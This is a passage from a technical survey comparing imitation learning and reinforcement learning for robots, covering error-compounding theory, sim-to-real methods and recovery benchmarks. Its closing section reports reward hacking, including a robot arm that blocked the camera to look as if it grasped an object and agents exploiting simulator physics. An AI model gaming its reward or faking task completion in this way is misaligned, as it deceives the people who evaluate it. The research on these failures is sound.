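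Their explanation is that practice builds a funnel. They plotted the gripper's positions during memory-card training and found that these gradually concentrated in a region that narrowed towards the slot. They then added random noise to the action at each recorded position and measured how much the Q-value changed. It changed a lot inside the funnel, which suggests that the network had learned which actions mattered there. With HG-DAgger, the gripper's positions were more spread out.

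According to this account, the robot makes its own mistakes during practice, and the reward reinforces whatever gets it back on course. HG-DAgger could learn the same thing only if an operator noticed and corrected each such mistake. The account is plausible and fits the plots, but they cover one task, and no experiment isolates the funnel as the cause. Luo and colleagues attribute some of the robustness to another source, crediting the gripper-relative coordinates for the robot's ability to insert a card while the motherboard is moving.

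### Other laboratories' results

HIL-SERL did far worse in tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a separate team at Tsinghua University. They ran the public code on their own robot with 20 demonstrations per task. Each result comes from 60 trials:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
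| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

HG-DAgger beats HIL-SERL on every task here, which reverses the ranking of imitation and reinforcement learning. Task difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the original HIL-SERL also learned to pick up and insert a USB connector.

Training time may be part of the explanation. ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes, and one of the team's cable-routing comparisons stopped at about 70 minutes. HIL-SERL's original developers needed one to six hours per task. Differences between operators are another possible cause. HIL-SERL relies on a person to intervene during training, and downloading the code doesn't give another team the developers' sense of when to do so. Researchers also tend to know their own method better than the ones they compare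 it with.

Luo, Wang and colleagues report the spread across batches of test trials, not across separate training runs, so an unlucky training run could also have lowered a score. Their results are best read as what another competent team got from HIL-SERL's public code in less time, and the original HIL-SERL results as what its developers can achieve.

ReF-HIL changes how the robot uses human experience in two ways. It learns a separate estimate of returns from successful human attempts and keeps the main Q-function from rating the actions in those attempts too low. It also learns which actions are close to what humans do in each situation, and builds a "fence" around them. Training moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated return inside the fence, and pulls it back if it goes outside.

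The fence limits how far reward can move behaviour from human practice, but whether it helps depends on the task. Removing it reduced success on cable routing by 18 percentage points but raised success on gear fitting from 95% to 100%. In another cable-routing test, the team kept the fence and added a penalty for differing from the reference action inside it. Success after about 70 minutes was 45%, compared with 90% without the penalty. This is consistent with the idea that constant pressure to imitate can hold a policy back, although the team trained each version only once.

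### Replacing the operator's corrections

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automate the interventions with AutoSERL, a system that uses a single demonstration as a guide. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the target, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

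The corrections stop permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of them. When the team left them on throughout a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then got worse.

AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on each of its six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. SERL, an earlier system without interventions, had 20 demonstrations and the same training times, and succeeded in 20 out of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four. On plug insertion, AutoSERL's policy took 54 steps and the demonstration that guided it took 99, so the policy wasn't simply replaying the demonstration.

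HIL-SERL also scored 50 out of 50 on every task here, in 6 to 70 minutes, although another laboratory got almost nothing from it. In Liu and colleagues' main tests, the scene was the same every time, which makes learning much easier. They trained with five random seeds on plug insertion, and all five runs reached or nearly reached 100%, but they don't report the same check for the other five tasks.

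AutoSERL doesn't need a person to steer the robot, but someone still labels each attempt as a success or failure. The system also depends on one demonstrated path, so it can't recover well on tasks that go wrong in many ways.

### Training in simulation

Developers can avoid most of these problems by training the robot in a physics simulator. Falls don't damage hardware, resets are instant, and the program can compute the reward from exact positions and speeds. Thousands of copies of the robot can also practise at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on a single graphics processor and trained a policy for walking on rough ground in about 20 minutes.

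The difficulty is that no simulator matches the real world exactly. A policy trained on one set of physics may depend on a level of friction or a motor response that the real robot doesn't have. Developers therefore often randomize the physics. Before each simulated attempt, the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. Writing ξ for one such set of values, the objective becomes:

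> maximize E over ξ of E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], averaging over episodes performed under physics ξ.

If the policy does well across the range, and the real robot lies within that range, the policy should work on the real robot without further training. A wider range is more likely to include the real robot, but it can also make the robot move cautiously, because the same movements have to work on both slippery and sticky floors.

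Developers can also make the simulator more accurate. For *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded how the motors of a real four-legged robot responded to commands and trained a network to reproduce those responses in simulation. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), much of the same team used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy that had access to the exact shape of the ground. They then trained a second policy to imitate the teacher using only the sensors in the robot's body. With the second policy, the robot walked over mud, snow and rubble, which the simulator had not included.

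Drone racing gives the clearest comparison with people. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous drone called Swift. Its policy learned from about 100 million simulated steps, with a reward for progress towards the next gate and a penalty for crashing. The team then used under a minute of real flight to correct the simulator's errors and trained the policy further. On a track it had trained for, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and flew the fastest lap.

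Simulation is harder to use for tasks such as fitting a timing belt, because the simulator has to predict how a flexible object will bend and catch. A policy can also learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. Dodeja and colleagues found that the policy with the highest success rate on a simulated door-opening task had learned motions that would not be feasible in the real world.

### Using recorded human motion

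Legged robots also rely on simulation because demonstrations are hard to collect. A person can steer a gripper with a mouse, but nobody can control a dozen or more leg joints many times a second while keeping the robot balanced. Motion capture of a person walking doesn't solve this because, like video of bare hands, it leaves out the motor commands a robot would need. Racing drones have skilled human pilots, but there are few of them, and near the limits of flight a small error in copying them can cause a crash.

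Recent work on humanoid robots uses the recordings as a target. Developers convert a person's motion into joint angles that fit the robot, then train a policy in simulation with a reward for staying close to them. A typical reward has this form:

> r = exp( −‖q − q_ref‖² / σ² )

Here q is the robot's current set of joint angles, q_ref is the recorded set for that moment, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls with error. A perfect match earns 1, and the reward approaches 0 as the gap grows. The robot gets this reward at every step, so it doesn't have to wait a long time for a first success before getting feedback.

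The robot learns to imitate a person by maximizing reward. A recording of the person specifies the motion, and the robot learns through practice which motor commands produce it. *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains humanoid policies this way, then runs them on the real robot and uses recordings of those runs to correct the simulation. NVIDIA's *SONIC* (2025) trains on about 700 hours of human motion.

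### What a skill costs

Earlier systems learned on real robots with very little human help, but needed far more practice. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues at Google had seven robot arms make 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from bins. The first attempts followed simple scripts, and the robots checked for success themselves. Training on this data gave an 87% success rate on unfamiliar objects, and another 28,000 attempts raised it to 96%.

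The table compares that system with its successors. Papers usually report training time rather than operator hours, so most of the operator figures are rough upper estimates based on session length, excluding setup.

| System | Demonstrations | Operator hours | Robot hours | Simulated steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt (2018) | None | Unclear; people mainly restocked the bins | About 800 | None | 96% on unfamiliar objects |
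| Swift (2023) | None | None spent demonstrating | Under a minute of flight to correct the simulator | Over 100 million | Won 15 of 25 races |
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | 20–30 per task | Up to 1–2.5 (6 for the timing belt) | 1–2.5 (6 for the timing belt) | None | 100% per task |
| AutoSERL (Liu and colleagues) | 1 per task | Up to 0.13–0.75, labelling attempts | 0.13–0.75 | None | 50 of 50 per task |
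| ReF-HIL (Luo, Wang and colleagues) | 20 per task | Up to 0.3–1.05 | 0.3–1.05 to reach 90% | None | 91.7–100% at the end of training |

These systems have no single ranking by sample efficiency because they use different kinds of samples. Swift needed the least robot time, but it also needed 100 million simulated steps and an accurate simulator, which engineers had to spend time building. QT-Opt needed no demonstrations, but it took hundreds of times as many robot hours as HIL-SERL. AutoSERL needed fewer demonstrations than HIL-SERL, but it took eight minutes of practice on USB insertion, compared with six for HIL-SERL.

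The skills also differ in breadth. QT-Opt's 800 hours produced one policy that could pick up objects it had never encountered. HIL-SERL's hour and a half produced a policy for one memory card in one kind of slot, and each new task requires training from scratch. HIL-SERL needs fewer hours for a single task, but QT-Opt could need fewer hours per object the robot can handle.

Pretraining complicates the comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation. Generalist claims to need an hour of robot data per task, which is similar to HIL-SERL's training time, but its method works only with a model pretrained on far more data. An hour of demonstrations may be cheaper for a company that already has such a model. But two hours of supervised practice is a small expense for a factory that needs one part inserted quickly and reliably all year.

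## Errors, recovery and changed conditions

A robot that works all year will sometimes start from an awkward position, encounter an unfamiliar part or get knocked in the middle of a job. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so a policy trained to imitate them has little guidance in these situations. Reinforcement learning exposes the robot to its own mistakes, but only those that occur in its training environment.

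### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes T steps and, in situations the demonstrator would reach, a cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step. The penalty for each step is 0 while the robot is on track and 1 while it is lost.

For the first mistake to come at step t, the policy has to get the first t − 1 steps right and then slip, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the slip takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it never finds its way back. It then pays for that step and every later one, or T − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives:

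> expected extra cost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ εT²

The inequality holds because the sum has T terms, each at most εT. Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic growth with task length in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the limit is 40 lost steps out of 200. The actual sum is about 19, and the limit is higher because the bound rounds every term up. Doubling the task's length quadruples the limit.

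Mistakes cost much less if the robot can undo them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider what would happen if the demonstrator took over right after a mistake. Suppose that a single mistake would then add at most u to the total cost. Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator with probability ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The limit is then:

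> expected extra cost ≤ uTε

The proof replaces the demonstrator with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement loses at most u steps, and only if the policy and the demonstrator disagree, so T replacements lose at most uTε steps on average. With the same numbers and u = 1, the limit is 0.2 steps, compared with 40 before. If each recovery takes five steps (u = 5), the limit is 1 step.

However, if the robot drops a glass, even a skilled operator can't undo the mistake. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to εT². The comparison between 40 and 0.2 also assumes the same ε in both formulas, but a cloned policy may err much more often in the situations it gets into than in those the demonstrator encountered. If it erred ten times as often there, the second limit would be 2. Both limits describe the worst case, and a real robot may do far better than either.

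### Training on the robot's own mistakes

The second bound applies only if the policy is accurate in the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects training data from those situations. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. Developers then run that policy, and an expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

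Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies achieves the linear bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected, so the guarantee is useful only if the network can imitate the expert in both the robot's bad situations and its good ones. In their experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

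DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to supply the right action at every moment while the robot does something else. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019; HG stands for "human-gated") is more natural for the operator, who watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, drives it back to a good position and then returns control. Only the stretches the operator drives go into the dataset.

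A policy trained to imitate human corrections copies clumsy ones along with good ones. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared HG-DAgger, on eight real tasks, with three methods that use reward. HG-DAgger was noticeably better in the first ten minutes of training. But when the task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, the operators fumbled, and HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as more of their corrections entered the data.

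### When the length of the task matters

Later theory gives several different answers to how fast errors grow, because it makes different assumptions about the task and the policy.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the quadratic term. They proved that for any algorithm given N demonstrations, there is some task of length T, with a finite number |S| of distinct situations, on which the expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N. Keeping that loss constant when the task gets twice as long requires four times as many demonstrations.

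The result holds even if the algorithm can query the expert during N attempts of its own, as DAgger does. Some situations are so rare that they never come up in training. The algorithm then has no data on what the expert would do or what its own actions would lead to, and in the worst-case task a wrong guess ruins the rest of the attempt. This is compatible with DAgger's linear bound, which applies only when mistakes are easy to undo. Rajaraman and colleagues can reduce the loss by a factor of at least √T, or about 14 for a 200-step task, if the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same situation) and the consequences of every action are known, as they would be with a perfect simulator.

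*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* identifies conditions under which the length of the task does no harm. A deterministic expert and its imitator pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever is in control. If the total reward for an attempt is at most R, a disagreement can lower it by at most R, however early it comes. In the running example, a 200-step attempt has about an 18% chance of containing a mistake. If the only reward is 1 for success, cloning can therefore lower the success rate by at most about 18 percentage points.

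The paper then shows that training with the loss −log π(a|o) limits the chance of any disagreement in an attempt, without a term for T. For a deterministic expert and a finite set of candidate policies Π, with probability at least 1 − δ:

> expected lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations would keep the loss below ten percentage points, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. (A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the number is only illustrative.)

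The set of candidate policies has to include the expert's policy, and the set's effective size mustn't grow with the task length T. The second condition usually holds if the same network makes every decision. If each step had its own policy, the number of candidates would grow with T, and the quadratic term could return. The first condition is harder to meet on a robot. An operator who can see behind the box has information the robot's camera lacks, so no policy based on the camera can match the operator exactly. Human operators also vary from one attempt to the next. For such experts, the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, though it still doesn't depend on T if the total reward is capped.

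### Errors in continuous actions

The results so far count an action as an error unless it matches the expert's exactly. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, and a network that should output 3.172 mm will almost never output exactly that. By this count the policy errs at almost every step, so the bounds become useless. A useful bound has to account for how large the errors are and whether they grow.

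If the gap between the robot and the demonstrated path grows by 5% at each step, an initial gap of 0.01 mm becomes 17 cm after 200 steps. If the gap instead shrinks by 5% at each step, it never exceeds 0.2 mm, even if the robot makes a new error of 0.01 mm at every step.

An imitator's errors can compound even when the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some tasks with stable physics and a smooth, deterministic expert, a simple imitator's error when it performs the task exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. "Simple" means that the policy responds smoothly to the current situation, has no memory, and adds at most a fixed amount of noise.

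The proof uses two versions of the physics, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too few to show which version the robot is in. Sending no commands would be safe in both versions, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Copying the expert's reactions closely enough to match the data stabilizes one version and destabilizes the other, where the imitator's reactions to small errors make those errors larger. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, random commands and no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the physics damped their errors.

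This is another reason to use the generative policies and action chunks described earlier. In this simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain regression even with a single, consistent expert, and executing chunks of actions helped further. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path can also prevent the exponential growth in error. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the physics itself is unstable, no algorithm can always avoid this growth using only the expert's ordinary demonstrations.

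Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turn these observations into two recommendations.

For stable systems, one recommendation is to execute several actions before observing again. During such a chunk, the robot doesn't react to its own small errors, so the physics has time to damp them. With long enough chunks, the robot's error when performing the task is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability. Predicting a long sequence doesn't help if the robot executes only the first action and then predicts again. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate.

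For unstable systems, they recommend adding noise to some of the demonstrations. While the expert acts, the computer slightly disturbs each command on its way to the robot:

> the robot executes u + σz, but the dataset records u

Here u is the expert's intended action, z is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. The developers also need some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise makes the robot drift from the expert's usual path. In a simulated running task, this method did about as well as methods that return to the expert for several rounds.

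| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with task length T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | One mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues | Training covers the robot's own situations, and recovery is cheap | Up to T |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite situations with unknown consequences, worst-case task | T², even if the expert answers questions |
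| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Logarithmic loss, expert among the candidate policies, same network at every step, capped reward | None |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth policy without memory | Exponential on some tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continuous actions, stable physics, long enough chunks | None |

A typical robot arm partly meets the conditions of the last row. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the fast low-level controller that pulls the arm towards its target position makes the arm's motion stable. The controller doesn't stabilise the objects the arm handles. If the arm drops a part, the part won't return by itself, whatever the gripper's target position. Compounding error is therefore likely to remain a problem in tasks with delicate contact.

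### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it predicts the demonstrator's actions from the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the light can predict braking very accurately from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian. Covering the light during training would remove this false cue, so a policy can perform worse when it is trained with more information.

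A robot's previous action can be just as misleading. Suppose a demonstrator holds the arm still for one second, at 50 commands a second, and then starts to move. A policy that repeats the previous command predicts 49 of the next 50 commands correctly, or 98%, but when it runs on the robot, it never moves the arm. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because repeating the previous command still predicts nearly every command correctly.

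DAgger breaks the false connection. If the robot sits still for too long, the expert labels the situation with a movement, so the dataset now contains cases where the previous command was "stay" and the right one is "go". Reward also exposes this particular mistake, because a robot that never moves can't complete the task. De Haan and colleagues find out which cues the policy should use by either asking the expert a few questions or scoring a few attempts by reward.

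A reward-trained policy can also rely on a misleading cue if that cue accompanies success throughout practice. For example, a robot that has practised under only one lamp can learn to locate the slot by the shadow that always falls beside it.

### Recovering from a push

The best direct comparison of how cloned and reward-trained policies recover from disturbances comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their own system, SiLRI, combines imitation and reward, and it varies the balance between them from one situation to the next. A network β estimates the average human action in each situation and how much human actions vary there. The policy π then minimizes:

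> [ −Q(o, π(o)) + λ(o) · ‖π(o) − β(o)‖² ] / ( λ(o) + 1 )

The first term draws the policy towards actions with a high expected return, Q, and the second draws it towards the average human action. The weight λ(o) rises if the policy strays too far from β, but the system allows more distance where people are inconsistent. SiLRI stays close to human actions when people all do the same thing, such as reaching for the knot, and relies more on reward when they struggle, such as when fitting the knot over the hook. In the cabinet-opening task, the average weight rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3.

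The comparison includes the pure imitator HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, and ConRFT, which fine-tunes a vision-language-action model using both reward and imitation. After training, Zhao and colleagues moved the object while the robot was approaching or pushing it. The table converts their success rates into successes out of 15 trials, first without and then with a disturbance:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
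|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 14 → 1 | 14 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 8 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 10 → 7 |
| Hanging a knot | 8 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 8 |
| Picking up a spoon | 13 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 13 → 9 | 13 → 12 |
| Total out of 60 | 43 → 13 | 25 → 12 | 35 → 20 | 53 → 41 |

Across the tasks, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL succeeded about equally often under disturbance, so learning from reward didn't by itself produce a more robust robot. HIL-SERL did better on only one task, the bin. But HIL-SERL had succeeded less often without disturbance, so it kept a larger share of its successes, about half compared with less than a third for HG-DAgger.

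The fairest comparisons are between policies that did equally well without disturbance. On the spoon task, HG-DAgger, ConRFT and SiLRI each succeeded 13 times without disturbance. With disturbance, HG-DAgger, which only imitates, succeeded 4 times, while the other two, which also used reward, succeeded 9 and 12 times. On the bin task, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL each succeeded 14 times without disturbance, but with it HG-DAgger succeeded once and HIL-SERL 5 times. That difference could be luck, but SiLRI's 14 successes on the bin task with disturbance are too many to be luck.

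SiLRI's main weakness was its gripper control, which it learned through simple behaviour cloning, whereas reward helped to train the arm's movements. On the knot task, its successes fell from 15 to 8, mainly because the gripper failed to close after the arm had moved above the knot. This fits the view that reward improves recovery, although closing a gripper at the right moment is also a different problem from moving an arm.

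The training procedure may have put HG-DAgger at a disadvantage. The first time the robot went badly off course, operators were supposed to let it continue until the attempt timed out. A reward-trained system can learn from that experience, but HG-DAgger learns only from the stretches a human controls. It might have become more robust if operators had stepped in earlier and demonstrated more recoveries. The disturbances were also fairly mild changes of position. Zhao and colleagues didn't test recovery with either the reward or the imitation term removed, so the contribution of each term remains uncertain.

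*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning in simulation, using each to fine-tune the vision-language-action model OpenVLA on a pick-and-place task. The version trained by reinforcement learning coped better with changes in execution, such as different starting positions and objects that moved partway through an attempt. Given this result and HIL-SERL's recoveries from jammed and dropped parts, reward is the better way to teach recovery, especially when combined with imitation. Imitation can close some of the gap if people deliberately demonstrate recoveries. Long action chunks hinder recovery under both methods, because a robot that executes a second's worth of commands without looking can't respond to a push until the second is over.

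### New objects and scenes

How well a robot handles unfamiliar objects and rooms seems to depend more on the variety of its training data than on whether it learned by imitation or from reward. π0.5, trained by imitation, and QT-Opt, trained from reward, both learned from varied data. π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes, and QT-Opt handled unfamiliar objects. HIL-SERL's memory-card policy was trained on only one kind of slot.

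Liu, Gao and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning on several kinds of novelty. The two did about equally well when the appearance of the scene changed, but reinforcement learning did better on what the researchers call semantic changes, such as unfamiliar objects and instructions. This is evidence that reward can improve generalization when both methods start from the same broad model. However, the experiments took place in simulation, where thousands of varied attempts are easy to run.

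On real robots, a change in appearance alone can greatly reduce performance. In *ReDOA*, Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026) taught a two-armed robot to rotate a box, open a drawer and roll a cylinder. They used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy in simulation, where it received the object's exact position. They then ran the teacher on the real robot, with printed markers on the object so that a camera could track its position. They painted over the markers in the recordings and trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher from ordinary camera images.

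A student trained with the markers visible rotated the box successfully in 73.3% of trials when the markers were present, but in only 53.3% after they were removed, even though the task and the motions were the same. Painting over the markers during training raised success without them to 70%. Another student, trained only on simulated images, succeeded in 14% of trials on the real robot, despite having twice as many demonstrations and varied lighting in the simulator.

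All these policies learned by imitation, so the results don't compare imitation with reinforcement learning, but they show how much a policy can depend on details irrelevant to the task. Large policies trained by imitation currently have the advantage in new scenes, because developers can collect demonstrations in a hundred homes more easily than they can set up supervised practice with a reward detector in each one. If both methods had equally varied experience, there would be little reason to expect imitation to do better.

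### Hazards missing from the training

The hardest conditions to prepare for are those the developers didn't model, such as a protruding edge, a person's hand or a slight error in the camera's position. Caution can still help, because a gripper that keeps well away from an object is less likely to hit something unexpected.

Kajitsuka and colleagues compared their students with policies trained on human demonstrations. Both used the same imitation algorithm and the same number of demonstrations per task, so the main difference was whether the demonstrator was a skilled operator or a reward-trained policy. Each result comes from 50 trials:

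| Task | Success, human demonstrations | Success, reward-trained teacher | Time, human demonstrations | Time, reward-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a box | 76% | 70% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Opening a drawer | 78% | 64% | 5.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Rolling a cylinder | 72% | 68% | 9.8 s | 8.0 s |

Learning from the reward-trained teacher made the robot faster on every task, but it succeeded 8 percentage points less often on average. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to smaller safety margins, since the teacher sometimes passed close to the object while the human operator kept the arms further away. Two or three of the ten starting positions in each test lay outside the range covered by the demonstrations, and the students of the reward-trained teacher collided with the box or drawer from some of these.

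The teacher's reward function rewarded progress, contact at the right points, and moving away at the end. It penalized unwanted contact, such as the robot hitting itself, but had no separate term for keeping a margin. In a simulator that gives the object's position almost exactly, passing close to an object is often the quickest route and rarely leads to a penalty. The team added noise to these positions during training, but evidently not enough to produce the operator's margins.

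While rotating the box, the operator moved slowly and left more room because one of the robot's hands was often hidden behind it. The cloned policy reproduced the wider margin without understanding the reason for it, and the margin helped in situations the operator hadn't demonstrated.

The evidence for this advantage is modest. Across all three tasks, the human-trained policies succeeded 113 times in 150 and the others 101 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Painting over the markers may also have removed useful shadows and lowered the others' score. The difference in speed is much clearer, and the reward-trained teacher was better on all three tasks by the team's combined measure of speed and success. That measure adds 1/t for a success, where t is the time taken, and subtracts 1/T for a failure, where T is the time limit. On the box task, an 8.8-second success adds 0.114 and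 a failure subtracts only 0.033, which would be too small a penalty if failures damaged the box.

Reward can protect better than imitation if the developers know the hazard and include it in the reward. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with a simple reward that penalized collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in ordinary traffic, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult simulated scenarios, the combination reduced failures by more than 38%. Human drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain few examples of the last moments before a collision, and the reward provided information about those moments.

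Imitation learning is better suited to hazards that people avoid by habit and developers forget to include in the reward. If the reward has no penalty for such a hazard, reinforcement learning can reinforce a faster route that leads the robot into it. Reinforcement learning is the better choice when developers can specify the danger and the robot can practise avoiding it.

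## Robots that earn reward without doing the task

The designer wants the robot to put a part in its slot, but the training program gets only a reward, which is a number from a formula, a camera or another neural network. Training works because this number usually rises when the task goes well, but training also strengthens any behaviour that raises the number without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming or reward exploitation.

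### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that compares two policies. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward the designer really wants, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the reward the program computes. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that:

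> J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the program rewards only the attic. A policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen has a true return of 2 and a measured return of 0, while one that cleans only the attic has a true and measured return of 1. The reward is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the measured return but lowers the true return. If the program rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch is possible between policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

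That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise. Its true return is 1.8 and its measured return is 0.9. Cleaning only the attic every time raises the measured return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all policies that can act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

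By this standard nearly every practical reward is hackable, so the label doesn't predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition. It starts from a reference policy and a measured reward that correlates with the true one on that policy's behaviour. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the measured reward is hackable if:

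> J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

Here π*_proxy is the policy that maximizes the measured reward and π_ref is the reference policy, which could be an imitator.

The earlier insertion example shows how the two definitions differ. When a blocked camera fools the detector 99% of the time, the ideal maximizer does worse than the imitator, so the reward is hackable under both definitions. At 95%, the maximizer does better than the imitator, so the reward is not hackable under the newer definition. It is still hackable under the older one, because the useless fumble scores 95% and the ordinary method only 90%.

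Early progress isn't very reassuring either. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true and measured rewards rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed.

### Flaws in formulas, cameras and physics

Designers often speed up learning by rewarding partial progress, a technique called shaping. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick sits on another. That face is also fairly high when the brick lies upside down on the table, so the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it.

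A correct reward formula can still give the wrong reward if it relies on a faulty sensor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a simulated running robot with a fault modelled on motion sensor failures in real legged robots. Whenever the robot moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough, the program added a bonus of ten times the contact force. A standard algorithm trained with the bonus performed worse on the original task than one trained without it. The researchers added this flaw deliberately, so the result doesn't indicate how often real sensors cause the problem.

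When a person judges a robot's behavior, the robot can earn reward by only appearing to do the task from that person's viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person repeatedly watches two video clips and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to these choices and trains the robot to maximize it. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

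A simulator's physics can be wrong even when the reward is right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour, including one about simulated agents playing hide-and-seek. The agents could push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, while the hiders learned to shove ramps through the wall at the right angle so nobody could use them. Both teams pursued the goals their designers had set, using methods that wouldn't work outside the simulator.

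### Learned world models

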